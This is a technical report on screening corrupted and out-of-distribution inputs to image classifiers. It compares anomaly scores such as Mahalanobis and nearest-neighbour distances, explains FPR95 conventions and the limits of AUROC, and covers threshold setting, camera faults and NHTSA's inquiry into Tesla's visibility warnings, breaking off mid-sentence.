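# Screening corrupted and out-of-distribution inputs before a classifier acts on them

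## What an input screen is and the two errors it can make

An image classifier outputs one label from a fixed list, usually with a confidence score. The list has no entry for "no picture". If something covers the camera's lens, the classifier processes the black frame as usual and passes a label such as "pedestrian" or "empty road" to whatever depends on it. An input screen is a test that a system applies to each input before it uses the classifier's answer. The test measures how far the input is from the classifier's training data and raises an alarm if the distance is too great.

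The classifier's own confidence is a poor substitute for an input screen. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. They attribute such high probabilities to the network's last step, which uses an exponential function to convert raw outputs into probabilities and so turns a small lead for one class into a large one.

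A camera image can go black when a worker's hand blocks the lens or the lights fail, and it can freeze when a sensor or communication link fails. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) give these examples in *Blackout vs. Freeze* and test both faults on two robot-control models, which turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. The models are not classifiers, but they also produce an output whatever the input. Both completed most of their tasks with working cameras. They completed about 13% and 12% when the wrist camera was black, and at most 3.6% when it was frozen. They kept sending commands to the arm under both faults.

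### Score, threshold and response

A screen consists of an anomaly score, a threshold and a response. The less an input resembles the training data, the higher its score. The screen flags any input whose score is above the threshold. The system may then discard the flagged input, pass it to a person or try to repair it.

*Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* (2016) describes one of the simplest working screens. Its software counts the pixels at each brightness level in a raw picture and checks that the counts fall within expected ranges. A picture taken through a covered lens fails the check, and the software then shows an error message and stops analysing the picture. On a field robot, the same error could stop the machine and call an operator.

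Brightness counts catch a covered lens but little else. A sharp, well-lit photograph of something that the classifier has no label for can have normal brightness counts. Most of the research therefore computes scores from values inside the classifier. A neural network works in layers, each of which turns a list of numbers into a new list, and the final layer produces one value per class. The list that the final layer receives is the input's feature vector, typically hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training tends to give pictures of the same class similar feature vectors, so the training data form clusters, and the distance from a new input's feature vector to the nearest cluster can serve as its anomaly score. Other screens use the final outputs and treat a low top probability as a sign of an anomaly. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting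 Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, collect a statistic from every layer and merge them into one score. They choose the threshold from clean examples, so that only a small share of these, say 1%, exceeds it.

The response gets the least attention in research papers, though it determines whether an alarm does any good. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating a screen in Tesla cars. Tesla's driver-assistance software, sold as Full Self-Driving, relies on cameras alone, and a "degradation detection system" is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has spoiled the view and warn the driver. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla, among other things, to explain a 2024 update that turned the warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. This change to the response could matter even if the score and the threshold were perfect,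 because a driver who overlooks the warning gets no benefit from it.

### From outlier tests to feature vectors

The idea is older than neural networks. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from a 1969 definition of an outlier as a sample that seems to deviate markedly from the others. The definition leaves open how to measure deviation, which is the choice of score, and how much deviation is too much, which is the choice of threshold. Choosing a score is hard for images, because an image can be close to the training images pixel by pixel and still show something very different. Work on neural-network classifiers grew quickly after Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the top class probability as a baseline score in 2016. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution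 Image Detection in Neural Networks*, improved that score by rescaling the network's outputs and slightly altering the input. In 2018 other researchers used distances between feature vectors, in particular the Mahalanobis distance, which scales distance in each direction by the data's spread in that direction. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers on an extra set of unrelated images so that the networks would output low confidence on anything unfamiliar.

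Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticise this line of work in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, arguing that training a network only to tell cats from dogs does not require it to learn the features that would set an aeroplane apart.

### Damaged inputs and unseen classes

Inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data are called out-of-distribution, or OOD. The term covers two situations that call for different treatment. In covariate shift, the input has changed but its true label has not. A blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a street at night, which is still a street, though a model trained only on daytime images may fail on it. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that is not on the classifier's list. The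 cat-and-dog classifier has "no hope" of labelling an aeroplane correctly, as Li and colleagues put it.

An alarm on an unseen class is therefore always justified, but an alarm on a slightly blurred cat may not be, since the classifier might well have got it right and the alarm would then discard a correct answer. Many researchers do not want an alarm on such images at all. *COOkeD* (2025), a detection method for images, counts altered pictures of known classes as in-distribution, on the ground that the classifier should be able to handle them. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used set of benchmarks, the standard test has only unseen classes on the OOD side, and a "full-spectrum" version adds altered pictures of known classes to the inputs that the detector should let through. A screen that flagged images from a fogged lens would score lower on the full-spectrum test, even if the operator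 wanted to know that the lens had fogged over. So a good benchmark result for OOD detection is little evidence that a screen will notice a failing camera, and a good full-spectrum result may even be evidence that it won't.

The black frame is a corrupted input, because the object is still in front of the camera and its label has not changed. But the frame contains no trace of the object, so any answer the classifier gives is a guess, as it would be for an unseen class. Any corruption that is severe enough has the same effect, so what matters in practice is how much evidence for the right label remains.

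Part of a corrupted input may be undamaged. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) sorts camera faults by whether they leave no image or an altered one. Condensation leaves no image, sand alters it, and heat can do either. Faults that alter the image also differ in how much of it they affect. *KS(conf)* (2018), a test for classifiers that run outside their specifications, simulates faults including dead pixels, which turn a random subset of the picture black or white, and blur and wrong exposure, which affect the whole picture. Similarly, in a table of sensor readings, one broken thermometer leaves the other columns sound. If only a few values are damaged, a system can estimate them from the good ones and keep the input, but if the whole input is damaged, it has no good values to work from.

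### False alarms and misses

A screen can flag a clean input, which is a false alarm, or let a corrupted or OOD input through, which is a miss. Suppose that a screen receives 1,000 clean frames and 100 bad ones. With invented but plausible figures, three settings of the threshold might give these counts:

| Threshold | Clean, flagged (false alarms) | Clean, passed | Bad, flagged | Bad, passed (misses) | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
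|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | 700 | 95 | 5 | 30% | 5% |
| Middle | 50 | 950 | 80 | 20 | 5% | 20% |
| High | 10 | 990 | 50 | 50 | 1% | 50% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of the 1,000 clean frames that the screen flags, and the miss rate is the share of the 100 bad frames that it passes. Raising the threshold from low to high removes 290 false alarms and lets 45 more bad frames through. All three rows use the same score. Lowering both rates together requires a score that overlaps less between clean and bad frames. Each rate is calculated within its own group, so neither changes when faults become rarer, but the share of alarms that are false rises.

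Which row is best depends on how much harm each error does, and in a car both can be serious. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that the agency reviewed, Tesla's system either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact, and an alarm that late is in practice a miss. Tesla's own analysis found that a later update to the detection system might have affected three of the nine. False alarms are also a problem, because the car may brake or slow down unnecessarily. In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA in effect asked Tesla to fill in the table above, requesting the counts of correct and wrong decisions, the threshold, and any rise in misses that came with updates meant to reduce false alarms.

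### What AUROC leaves out

Researchers usually compare anomaly scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots the detection rate (one minus the miss rate) against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen in-distribution input. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

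AUROC depends only on how a score ranks inputs. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's noise experiment, the network gave noise an average confidence of 91%, but a score based on the top probability still reached an AUROC of 0.90 because most real digits got even higher confidence.

A deployed screen, however, runs at one threshold, where AUROC can be very misleading. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) simulated detectors with the same AUROC but very different errors. Two of them score 0.847. When set to flag 5% of clean inputs, the first misses 46% of OOD inputs and the second misses 80%. When set to catch 95% of OOD inputs, the first flags 61% of clean inputs and the second flags 46%. Which detector is better therefore depends on the threshold setting, and AUROC alone doesn't show this.

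An AUROC of 1 guarantees only that some threshold exists with no errors of either kind. If the highest clean score is just below the lowest OOD score, a slightly misplaced threshold will produce many errors. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend plotting both error rates against the threshold to show how quickly they rise on either side of the best setting. They also object to the common practice of choosing a new threshold for each OOD test set, since a screen in use has one threshold for all inputs.

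### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

Most papers report both AUROC and the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", often shortened to FPR95. The name has two opposite meanings that are easily confused.

Liang and colleagues call in-distribution inputs positive. At a true positive rate of 95%, the screen passes 95% of clean inputs, so the false-alarm rate is 5%. The false positives are OOD inputs that the screen accepts, so the reported figure, FPR95, is the miss rate. Hendrycks and colleagues call OOD inputs positive. At a true positive rate of 95%, the screen catches 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the false-alarm rate. The invented screen in the table above would have an FPR95 of 20% by the first convention and 30% by the second.

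Published figures can look deceptively alike. Both papers report on the top-probability score for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

| Paper | "Positive" means | Held at 5% | Reported "FPR95" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | in-distribution | false-alarm rate | 34.7%, a miss rate |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | OOD | miss rate | 34.9%, a false-alarm rate |

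The networks and the OOD test images also differed, so the near-match between the two numbers is a coincidence, but a reader comparing them would mistake it for a replication.

Papers still disagree on which inputs count as positive. The first *OpenOOD* (2022) benchmark and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) both count in-distribution inputs as positive, while Raghuram and colleagues use "false positive rate" for false alarms. Some works mix the two conventions. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, treats OOD inputs as positive but measures the false positive rate at the point where 95% of in-distribution data is correctly classified. By that definition the rate would always be 5%, so the paper presumably means the miss rate. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines FPR95 as the proportion of OOD inputs accepted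 as in-distribution, but in the same sentence calls it a measure of "false alarms". The safest way to tell which error a paper reports is to check which group of inputs the 95% refers to. AUROC does not depend on the convention, because swapping the labels and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

From here on, "false-alarm rate" means the share of clean, in-distribution inputs that a screen flags, and "miss rate" means the share of corrupted or OOD inputs that it lets through. This report uses these terms even where the original paper used different ones.

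## Measuring how far an input lies from the training data

A distance-based anomaly score depends on how the input is represented and how the distance between two representations is measured. Most current scores represent the input by its feature vector. They differ in how they measure distance, and this matters enough that some of them rate a completely black image as an ordinary photograph.

### The Mahalanobis score

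Straight-line distance treats a one-unit deviation the same in every direction, even though some features vary more than others. Among pictures of cats, one feature may range over ten units while another hardly changes, so a deviation of two units is ordinary for the first feature but very unusual for the second. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by measuring each deviation relative to the data's spread in that direction.

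Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, trace the score to a 2018 paper by Lee and colleagues. That paper took features from several layers of the network, and later work has settled on the last feature vector alone. The preparation happens once, after training:

1. Run every training example $x_i$ through the network and record its feature vector $\phi(x_i)$.
2. Average the feature vectors of each class $c$ to get the class mean $\mu_c$.
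3. Subtract from every feature vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from all these deviations together. The matrix records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together.

With $N_c$ training examples in class $c$ and $N$ in total, that is

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\phi(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c)(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c)^{\top}.$$

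The anomaly score of a new input $x$ is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

$$s(x) = \min_c\;(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

The inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ does the dividing by spread. Squaring does not change which of two inputs has the higher score.

Suppose there are two features and one class, with its mean at (0, 0). The features vary independently. The first has a variance of 4 and the second 0.25, so their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5.

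| Point | Ordinary distance | Calculation | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 ÷ 2 | 1.5 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 ÷ 0.5 | 4 |

The second point is closer to the class mean in ordinary distance but much farther in Mahalanobis distance. If the class follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with these variances, about 32% of its members have a larger Mahalanobis distance than the first point, and only about 0.03% have a larger one than the second. With more than one class, the method computes the distance to each class mean and uses the smallest.

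The score assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape and size. The second assumption is partly necessary because a single class may have too few examples to estimate its own covariance matrix. ImageNet, the standard large test collection, has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, or roughly 1,300 per class. A feature vector can have 2,048 entries, and a covariance matrix computed from fewer examples than entries has no inverse. Pooling the deviations of all classes into one shared matrix avoids this problem.

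### The nearest-neighbour score

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, do without class means and covariance. They divide each training example's feature vector by its length, so that every vector has length 1, and store the results. A new input's vector gets the same treatment. The score is the straight-line distance from the new vector to its k-th closest stored vector:

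$$z = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert}, \qquad s(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)}\rVert.$$

Between vectors of length 1, distance depends only on the angle between them. In a small example, the stored feature vectors are (6, 8), (8, 6) and (5, 12), and k is 2. One new input has the vector (12, 16), which points in the same direction as the first stored vector but is twice as long. Another has the vector (3, 0), which is shorter than the stored vectors and points in a different direction.

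| New input | Distance to (6, 8) | Distance to (8, 6) | Distance to (5, 12) | Score (second-smallest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 16), original lengths | 10.0 | 10.8 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| (3, 0), original lengths | 8.5 | 7.8 | 12.2 | 8.5 |
| (12, 16), all lengths set to 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (3, 0), all lengths set to 1 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.89 |

With the original vector lengths, the input with the unfamiliar direction looks more normal than the other input. Normalising the lengths reverses the order. When Sun and colleagues skipped normalisation on ImageNet, the miss rate rose by 61 percentage points. In their network, clean inputs had longer feature vectors than OOD inputs, so the clean vectors lay far from one another even when they pointed the same way.

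A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training example, but if k is too large, the k-th neighbour may belong to another class. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Averaging the distances to the first k neighbours worked about as well as using the k-th alone.

An input can be scored by its distance to the k-th nearest training example, since a short distance indicates a region dense with training examples. A threshold on this distance provably gives the same decisions as an optimal classifier using the estimated density, provided that OOD inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense regions. Real OOD inputs may not meet this condition. For example, a photograph of a dog breed that isn't among the classifier's classes will probably land close to the breeds that are.

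### Assumptions, memory and computing time

The nearest-neighbour score needs no class labels and makes no assumption about the shape of the clusters, but it does need enough stored examples near every kind of clean input. Sun and colleagues ran a standard test for Gaussian shape on the feature vectors of each class, and the vectors failed. The Mahalanobis model, which assumes that shape, is therefore wrong, but the result doesn't show how much harm this does, because with enough examples such a test detects even small departures.

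Memory is where the two scores differ most. The figures below are for ImageNet and a network with 2,048 features, at four bytes per number:

| Score | What the screen stores | Numbers stored | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 1,000 class means and one matrix | 6.2 million | 25 MB |
| Nearest neighbour, all training examples | 1.28 million feature vectors | 2.6 billion | 10.5 GB |
| Nearest neighbour, 1% sample | 12,800 feature vectors | 26 million | 105 MB |

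Using only a sample of the training examples barely changes detection. Sun and colleagues measured a miss rate of 54.7% with all the training examples and 54.3% with a random 1% of them, for which they reduced k in proportion, from 1,000 to 10. These miss rates, and all others in the rest of this section, are for thresholds set to flag 5% of clean inputs.

They also timed both scores on ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015 that researchers still use as a reference. Each image took 7.0 milliseconds with the top-probability score, which computes no distances. The nearest-neighbour score took 10.3 milliseconds with all the training examples and 7.0 with the sample, and the Mahalanobis score took 35.8.

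That last figure probably has more to do with the program than with the method. Applying the full matrix separately for each of 1,000 classes takes about 4 billion multiplications. The screen can get the same answer with about 6 million by rescaling the feature vector once, as in the example above where the two coordinates were divided by 2 and 0.5, and then measuring its ordinary distance to class means rescaled in advance. A more lasting drawback is that small rounding errors can become large ones when some combination of features hardly varies in the training data, because inverting the matrix then means dividing by a number close to zero.

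### Why short feature vectors look normal

The Mahalanobis score works well on some networks and badly on others that classify just as accurately. Müller and Hein compared two vision transformers on NINCO, a set of photographs that people had checked to make sure none shows an ImageNet class. The score missed 31.3% of these photographs with ViT-B16 and 58.2% with SwinV2-B, although SwinV2-B is the more accurate classifier (87.1% against 84.5%).

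They found that the main cause was the lengths of the feature vectors. Under a Gaussian model with many features, length should hardly vary. For example, if 1,024 features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, nearly every vector has a length between 30 and 34, because large and small squared values average out. Vectors drawn from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B's features did have very similar lengths, but the lengths of the real feature vectors varied far more, both within and between classes.

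The assumption of a shared covariance failed too. The variance of a single class in a random direction typically differed from the shared value by about half in SwinV2-B and by about a fifth in the ViT-B16, whose vectors had nearly constant lengths.

In SwinV2-B and several other networks, short feature vectors got low anomaly scores whether or not the input was clean. To test this, Müller and Hein multiplied the feature vectors of OOD images by a constant and left those of clean images unchanged. The screen caught every OOD image when the constant was 2 and none when it was 0.5 or even 0.

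A list of zeros can pass as a photograph because even clean photographs score well above zero. A clean input deviates a little from its class mean in each of 1,024 directions. The score measures these deviations in units of the average spread, so the squared deviations of the training examples add up to 1,024 on average. This follows from how the covariance matrix is computed and holds for any shape of data. The score for a list of zeros is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the origin to the nearest class mean. If that is below 1,024, the zeros score as more normal than a typical training photograph does against its own class.

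Black and single-colour images come close to this case. They contain little for the network to detect, so its activations stay small and the feature vector has a small norm. A plain Mahalanobis score can therefore miss a covered lens.

Flagging inputs with short feature vectors would not be a safe alternative, because OOD inputs do not always have them. Sun and colleagues saw shorter vectors for OOD inputs, but Müller and Hein found that the NINCO photographs often had longer vectors than ImageNet's own, while synthetic noise had shorter ones. To correct for these differences, Müller and Hein's method, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length, as the nearest-neighbour score already did, and then computes the class means, covariance matrix and distances as before.

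Normalising brought the real features closer to a Gaussian shape and made the class variances more alike. It also spread the false alarms more evenly across classes. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, SwinV2-B's screen flagged clean images from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalising and from 728 after. This matters to an operator whose camera mostly captures a few classes, because the false-alarm rate for one of them can be much higher than the 5% average.

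### The comparison on 44 models

Müller and Hein tested the remedy on 44 publicly available ImageNet classifiers and five sets of OOD images. They included an earlier attempt to repair the Mahalanobis score, the relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021 for OOD inputs that closely resemble the training data. It fits one extra Gaussian to all training features regardless of class and subtracts the distance under that model:

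$$s_{\text{rel}}(x) = \min_c d(x,\mu_c) - d_{\text{all}}(x).$$

Here $d(x,\mu_c)$ is the squared distance to a class mean, and $d_{\text{all}}(x)$ is the squared distance to the mean of all the training data, measured with that data's covariance. An input that is unusual for a reason unrelated to its class, such as an odd background, has large values of both distances, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of the shared increase.

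The table gives miss rates averaged over the 44 models. The two "near" sets contain classes similar to ImageNet's, and the three "far" sets contain less similar images, such as textures.

| Score | All five sets | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top class probability | 52.7% | 65.6% | 44.0% |
| Nearest neighbour (normalised) | 48.9% | 69.5% | 35.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 62.5% | 29.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 58.8% | 30.5% |
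| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 38.9% | 53.3% | 29.3% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 34.9% | 52.9% | 23.0% |

Normalising the features lowered the ordinary Mahalanobis score's average miss rate from 42.5% to 34.9%. The relative Mahalanobis distance helped on out-of-distribution sets close to the training data, as Ren and colleagues intended, but it has no advantage on average once the features are normalised.

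When Müller and Hein normalised the features for both scores, the Mahalanobis score had a lower average miss rate than nearest neighbours on all 44 models. This also overturns an earlier result from Sun and colleagues, who reported a miss rate of 54.7% for nearest neighbours and 87.4% for the Mahalanobis score on ResNet-50. They had normalised the features only for nearest neighbours, so the two scores differed in normalisation as well as method.

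Normalising the feature vectors worsened detection for three models. Two are vision transformers trained with a recipe that already gives vectors of similar length, so normalising had little to correct. The third is ResNet-50, whose overall miss rate rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. Its miss rate fell from 75.5% to 65.4% on near sets but rose from 32.2% to 43.0% on far sets. The length of ResNet-50's feature vectors evidently carries some information about distant inputs, which normalising discards.

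The best combination used EVA02-L14, a large transformer and the most accurate of the 44 classifiers, and still let through 17.7% of OOD images. Some of these misses are not real errors, because most of the OOD sets contain a few images that do show ImageNet classes. On NINCO, which has no such images, the average miss rate still fell by 10.9 points, from 53.8% to 42.9%.

### Black frames and other synthetic images

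None of the five sets resembles a camera fault. The closest tests in Müller and Hein's study are a group of 17 that use simple synthetic images, including black pictures, single-colour pictures and several kinds of noise. A person would see that none of these images is a photograph of anything. Müller and Hein counted a test as failed if the miss rate was 10% or more.

| Model | Failed, original lengths | Failed, normalised |
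|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, extra pretraining | 10 of 17 | 0 |
| ViT-B16, image-text pretraining | 14 of 17 | 0 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, extra pretraining | 5 of 17 | 0 |
| SwinV2-B, ImageNet only | 12 of 17 | 6 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet only | 16 of 17 | 15 |
| DeiT3-B16, ImageNet only | 14 of 17 | 15 |

Normalising appears to solve the problem completely in the first three rows, but the last three show that its success depends on the network. Of the 39 models Müller and Hein list, 17 of the 21 with extra pretraining on a larger image collection passed every test after normalising, compared with only 2 of the 18 trained on ImageNet alone. Short vectors therefore can't be the whole explanation. In the models trained on ImageNet alone, the vectors for some synthetic images presumably point in the same directions as those for real photographs.

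A feature-based screen may not flag a black frame. It takes minutes to test this by running a few black, grey and noisy images through the actual network and looking at their scores. If the screen accepts them, the simple brightness check can still catch a covered lens.

### Using more than the nearest class

The Mahalanobis score keeps the smallest of the class distances and discards the rest. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, found useful information in what it discards. A clean input tends to be close to one class mean and far from all the others. An OOD input is more often moderately far from every class, so its class distances vary less. They subtract a multiple of the variance of these distances from the normalised Mahalanobis score:

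$$s(x) = \min_c d_c(x) - \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c[d_c(x)].$$

In an invented example with four classes, a clean input has squared distances of 10, 50, 50 and 50, and an OOD input has 10, 20, 20 and 20. The ordinary score is 10 for both. The variances are 300 and 18.75, so with α = 0.05 the new scores are −5 and about 9, which a threshold can separate.

Kim and Yoon attribute the pattern to neural collapse, a tendency of long-trained classifiers to pull each class's feature vectors together and space the class means equally far apart. Spacing ImageNet's 1,000 class means equally requires at least 999 features. The explanation fits their results on three ImageNet networks. The variance term raised AUROC by about 1.2 percentage points on ResNet-50 and Swin-B, which have more than 1,000 features, but by only 0.3 on ViT-B, which has 768.

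Averaged over these networks and five OOD sets, the miss rate was 62.9% for the plain Mahalanobis score, 47.4% with normalised features, and 44.7% with both normalised features and the variance term. Most of the improvement comes from normalising. The variance term alone is little better than chance, with a miss rate of 88.9% compared with 95% for a random score.

The term also adds a setting, α, that has to be tuned. Kim and Yoon tuned it on validation data that included OOD images and got values between 0.05 and 0.1. At 0.2, ResNet-50's validation AUROC fell from 92.8% to 89.3%, so a poorly chosen α can lower performance by more than the term improves it. An operator with no examples of likely faults has no obvious way to tune α. Kim and Yoon also tried a ratio of the two quantities, which doesn't need α. On ResNet-50 it did slightly better than the tuned version, with a miss rate of 40.0%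 compared with 41.3%.

### Correcting the covariance matrix

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness. A few outliers in the training data can inflate the measured variance in some direction. In the two-feature example, if outliers raised the second variance from 0.25 to 4, the point (0, 2) would be at a Mahalanobis distance of 1 instead of 4 and would no longer stand out.

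Their correction subtracts the new input's own contribution from the covariance matrix before computing the input's distance. This is meant to make the score more sensitive in the direction where that input lies. They restrict the change to directions in which the training data vary little, to leave the main structure of the classes intact. The subtraction can produce a matrix that no longer defines a proper distance, and they work out conditions under which the result stays non-negative.

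They tested the method on six OOD sets for ImageNet. The last row is DINO, a network trained on images without labels.

| Network | Mahalanobis, original lengths | Nearest neighbour | Corrected covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 57.5% | 51.8% |
| DeiT | 73.9% | 76.2% | 68.3% |
| Swin-B | 52.1% | 65.2% | 51.9% |
| ViT | 27.1% | 34.4% | 26.9% |
| DINO | 39.3% | 63.9% | 38.2% |

The gain is very large on ResNet-50 and close to zero on ViT and Swin-B. Even on ResNet-50, the correction explains only part of the gain, because Guo and colleagues also normalise the features. In their breakdown of the method, a Mahalanobis distance on normalised features without the correction already reached 60.4%. They do not compare their method with Mahalanobis++, which appeared at the same conference, so it is unclear which is better on a given network.

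Their breakdown also supports subtracting each class's own mean before computing the covariance, as the original procedure does. Without this step, the covariance matrix includes the distances between classes as well as the spread within them. On the ViT, using only the spread within classes lowered the miss rate of a partial version of the method from 32.3% to 27.1%.

### Which features and which distance

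For a large pretrained network with many classes, the evidence favours the Mahalanobis score on normalised features. Of the scores Müller and Hein compared, it had the lowest miss rate on 30 of their 44 models. It also needs little memory and has no settings to tune except the threshold. The variance term is worth adding if the network has more features than classes and some OOD examples are available for tuning.

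Results on small datasets are much less clear. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and three other small-image datasets. It grouped the OOD sets by how much they differed from the training data and identified the scores that were statistically tied for first. Normalising the features improved the Mahalanobis score in 93% of comparisons on a convolutional network and 61% on a vision transformer, but the normalised version was rarely among the scores tied for first. On ImageNet, the normalised version was the best score more often than any other, in 34% of cases compared with 6% for the plain version.

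What did reach the top group on small pictures depended on the network and on the OOD inputs:

| Network | OOD inputs similar to the training data | Very different OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, trained from scratch | scores from the final layer's raw outputs | scores that compare features with class means or decision boundaries |
| Vision transformer, pretrained | no consistent winner | mostly scores that measure the part of the feature vector outside the training data's main directions |

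Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which scores would work best on a new network from how tightly its classes cluster, without using any out-of-distribution data. This worked well from one convolutional network to another, but on ImageNet models and vision transformers the predicted shortlist was about as good as a random one of the same length. So the only reliable way to choose a score for a small classifier is still to try several on examples of the inputs the screen has to catch.

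Nearest neighbours are still a sensible choice in some of these cases. On CIFAR-10, Kim and Yoon measured a miss rate of 45.7% for nearest neighbours and 49.6% for the normalised Mahalanobis score, which fell to 45.6% with the variance term added. Nearest neighbours are also convenient when there are no class labels or the reference data change often, because new examples can be added directly to the store. But their poor result on DINO shows that training the network without labels is no reason to prefer them.

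The choice of network can matter more than the choice of distance. With normalised features, ConvNeXt-B missed 44.6% of OOD images when trained on ImageNet alone and 24.3% when first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. This 20-point gap is more than twice the average gain from normalising. Part of the gap may be an artefact, since the larger version probably includes some classes that the tests treat as unseen.

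The training method also matters. Supervised contrastive training, which pulls feature vectors of the same class together, cut the miss rate of Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour method on ResNet-50 from 54.7% to 38.5%. However, it makes normalising the vectors essential. On a ResNet-50 trained this way, Müller and Hein found that the Mahalanobis score missed 95.5% of OOD images when the vectors kept their original lengths, which is no better than chance, and 44.5% when they were normalised.

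All these comparisons use a single feature vector for the whole input, although a system can compute distances for separate parts to find which one is damaged. Their test inputs also come almost entirely from unseen classes. A blurred or partly covered picture of a known class may have nearly the same feature vector as a clean one, and then no distance formula can separate them.

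## Setting the alarm threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate

An anomaly score has no natural cut-off, since a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1,100 can be ordinary for one network and extreme for another. The operator therefore chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate, say 1% of clean inputs, and then finds the threshold that produces it. The textbook formulas for this threshold tend to fail on real feature vectors. Counting how many clean examples score above a candidate threshold works better, and this method has a guarantee that requires very few assumptions.

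### The chi-square threshold

If the feature vectors of a class follow a Gaussian distribution, the squared Mahalanobis distance from a clean input to its class mean is a sum of squared independent standard normal variables, one per feature. This sum follows a chi-square distribution, whose quantiles any statistics package can compute. For two features, the 99% quantile (the value that 99% of draws stay below) is 9.21, so a screen that flags squared distances above that value should flag 1% of clean inputs.

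With many features, the formula leaves little room for error. For 1,024 features, the 99% quantile is about 1,132, only 11% above the average of 1,024. Suppose one class is Gaussian but spreads 10% more widely in every direction than the shared covariance matrix implies. Its squared distances are then 21% larger and average 1,239, so the threshold meant to flag 1% of clean inputs flags about 98% of the clean inputs in that class. If the class instead spread 10% less, it would almost never set off the alarm.

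Real networks depart from the model by more than this. Müller and Hein found heavy tails as well as the differences in variance between classes. They subtracted each class mean from the training features of two transformers, SwinV2-B and DeiT3, and compared the results with a Gaussian along several directions. Extreme values were much more common than in a Gaussian. The features of their ViT-B16 were close to Gaussian, so a chi-square threshold might work for that network. But an operator would need clean data to check this, and could set the threshold directly from the same data.

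The formula also fails on simpler signals. Engelstad, Darr and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Series Anomaly Classification for Launch Vehicle Propulsion Systems*, simulated the loading and pressurising of a rocket's propellant tank and computed Mahalanobis distances for short stretches of the pressure and temperature signals. Valves open and close during the simulation, which puts kinks in the signals. The cut-off needed to pass a given share of fault-free stretches was often 30% or 40% above the Gaussian value. These distances are not squared, so the squared cut-off would be 69% to 96% above the chi-square quantile. Instead of using the formula, they set the cut-off at the distance that 99% of the simulated fault-free data stayed below.

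### Taking the threshold from clean examples

To set the threshold, the operator scores a set of clean examples, sorts the scores, and picks the value that only the tolerated share of them exceeds. This works for any score, including the nearest-neighbour distance, which has no chi-square formula. Müller and Hein set their 5% false-alarm rate this way, as did Kim and Yoon.

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) gives the exact position in the sorted list. With $n$ scores and a target rate $\alpha$, it is the

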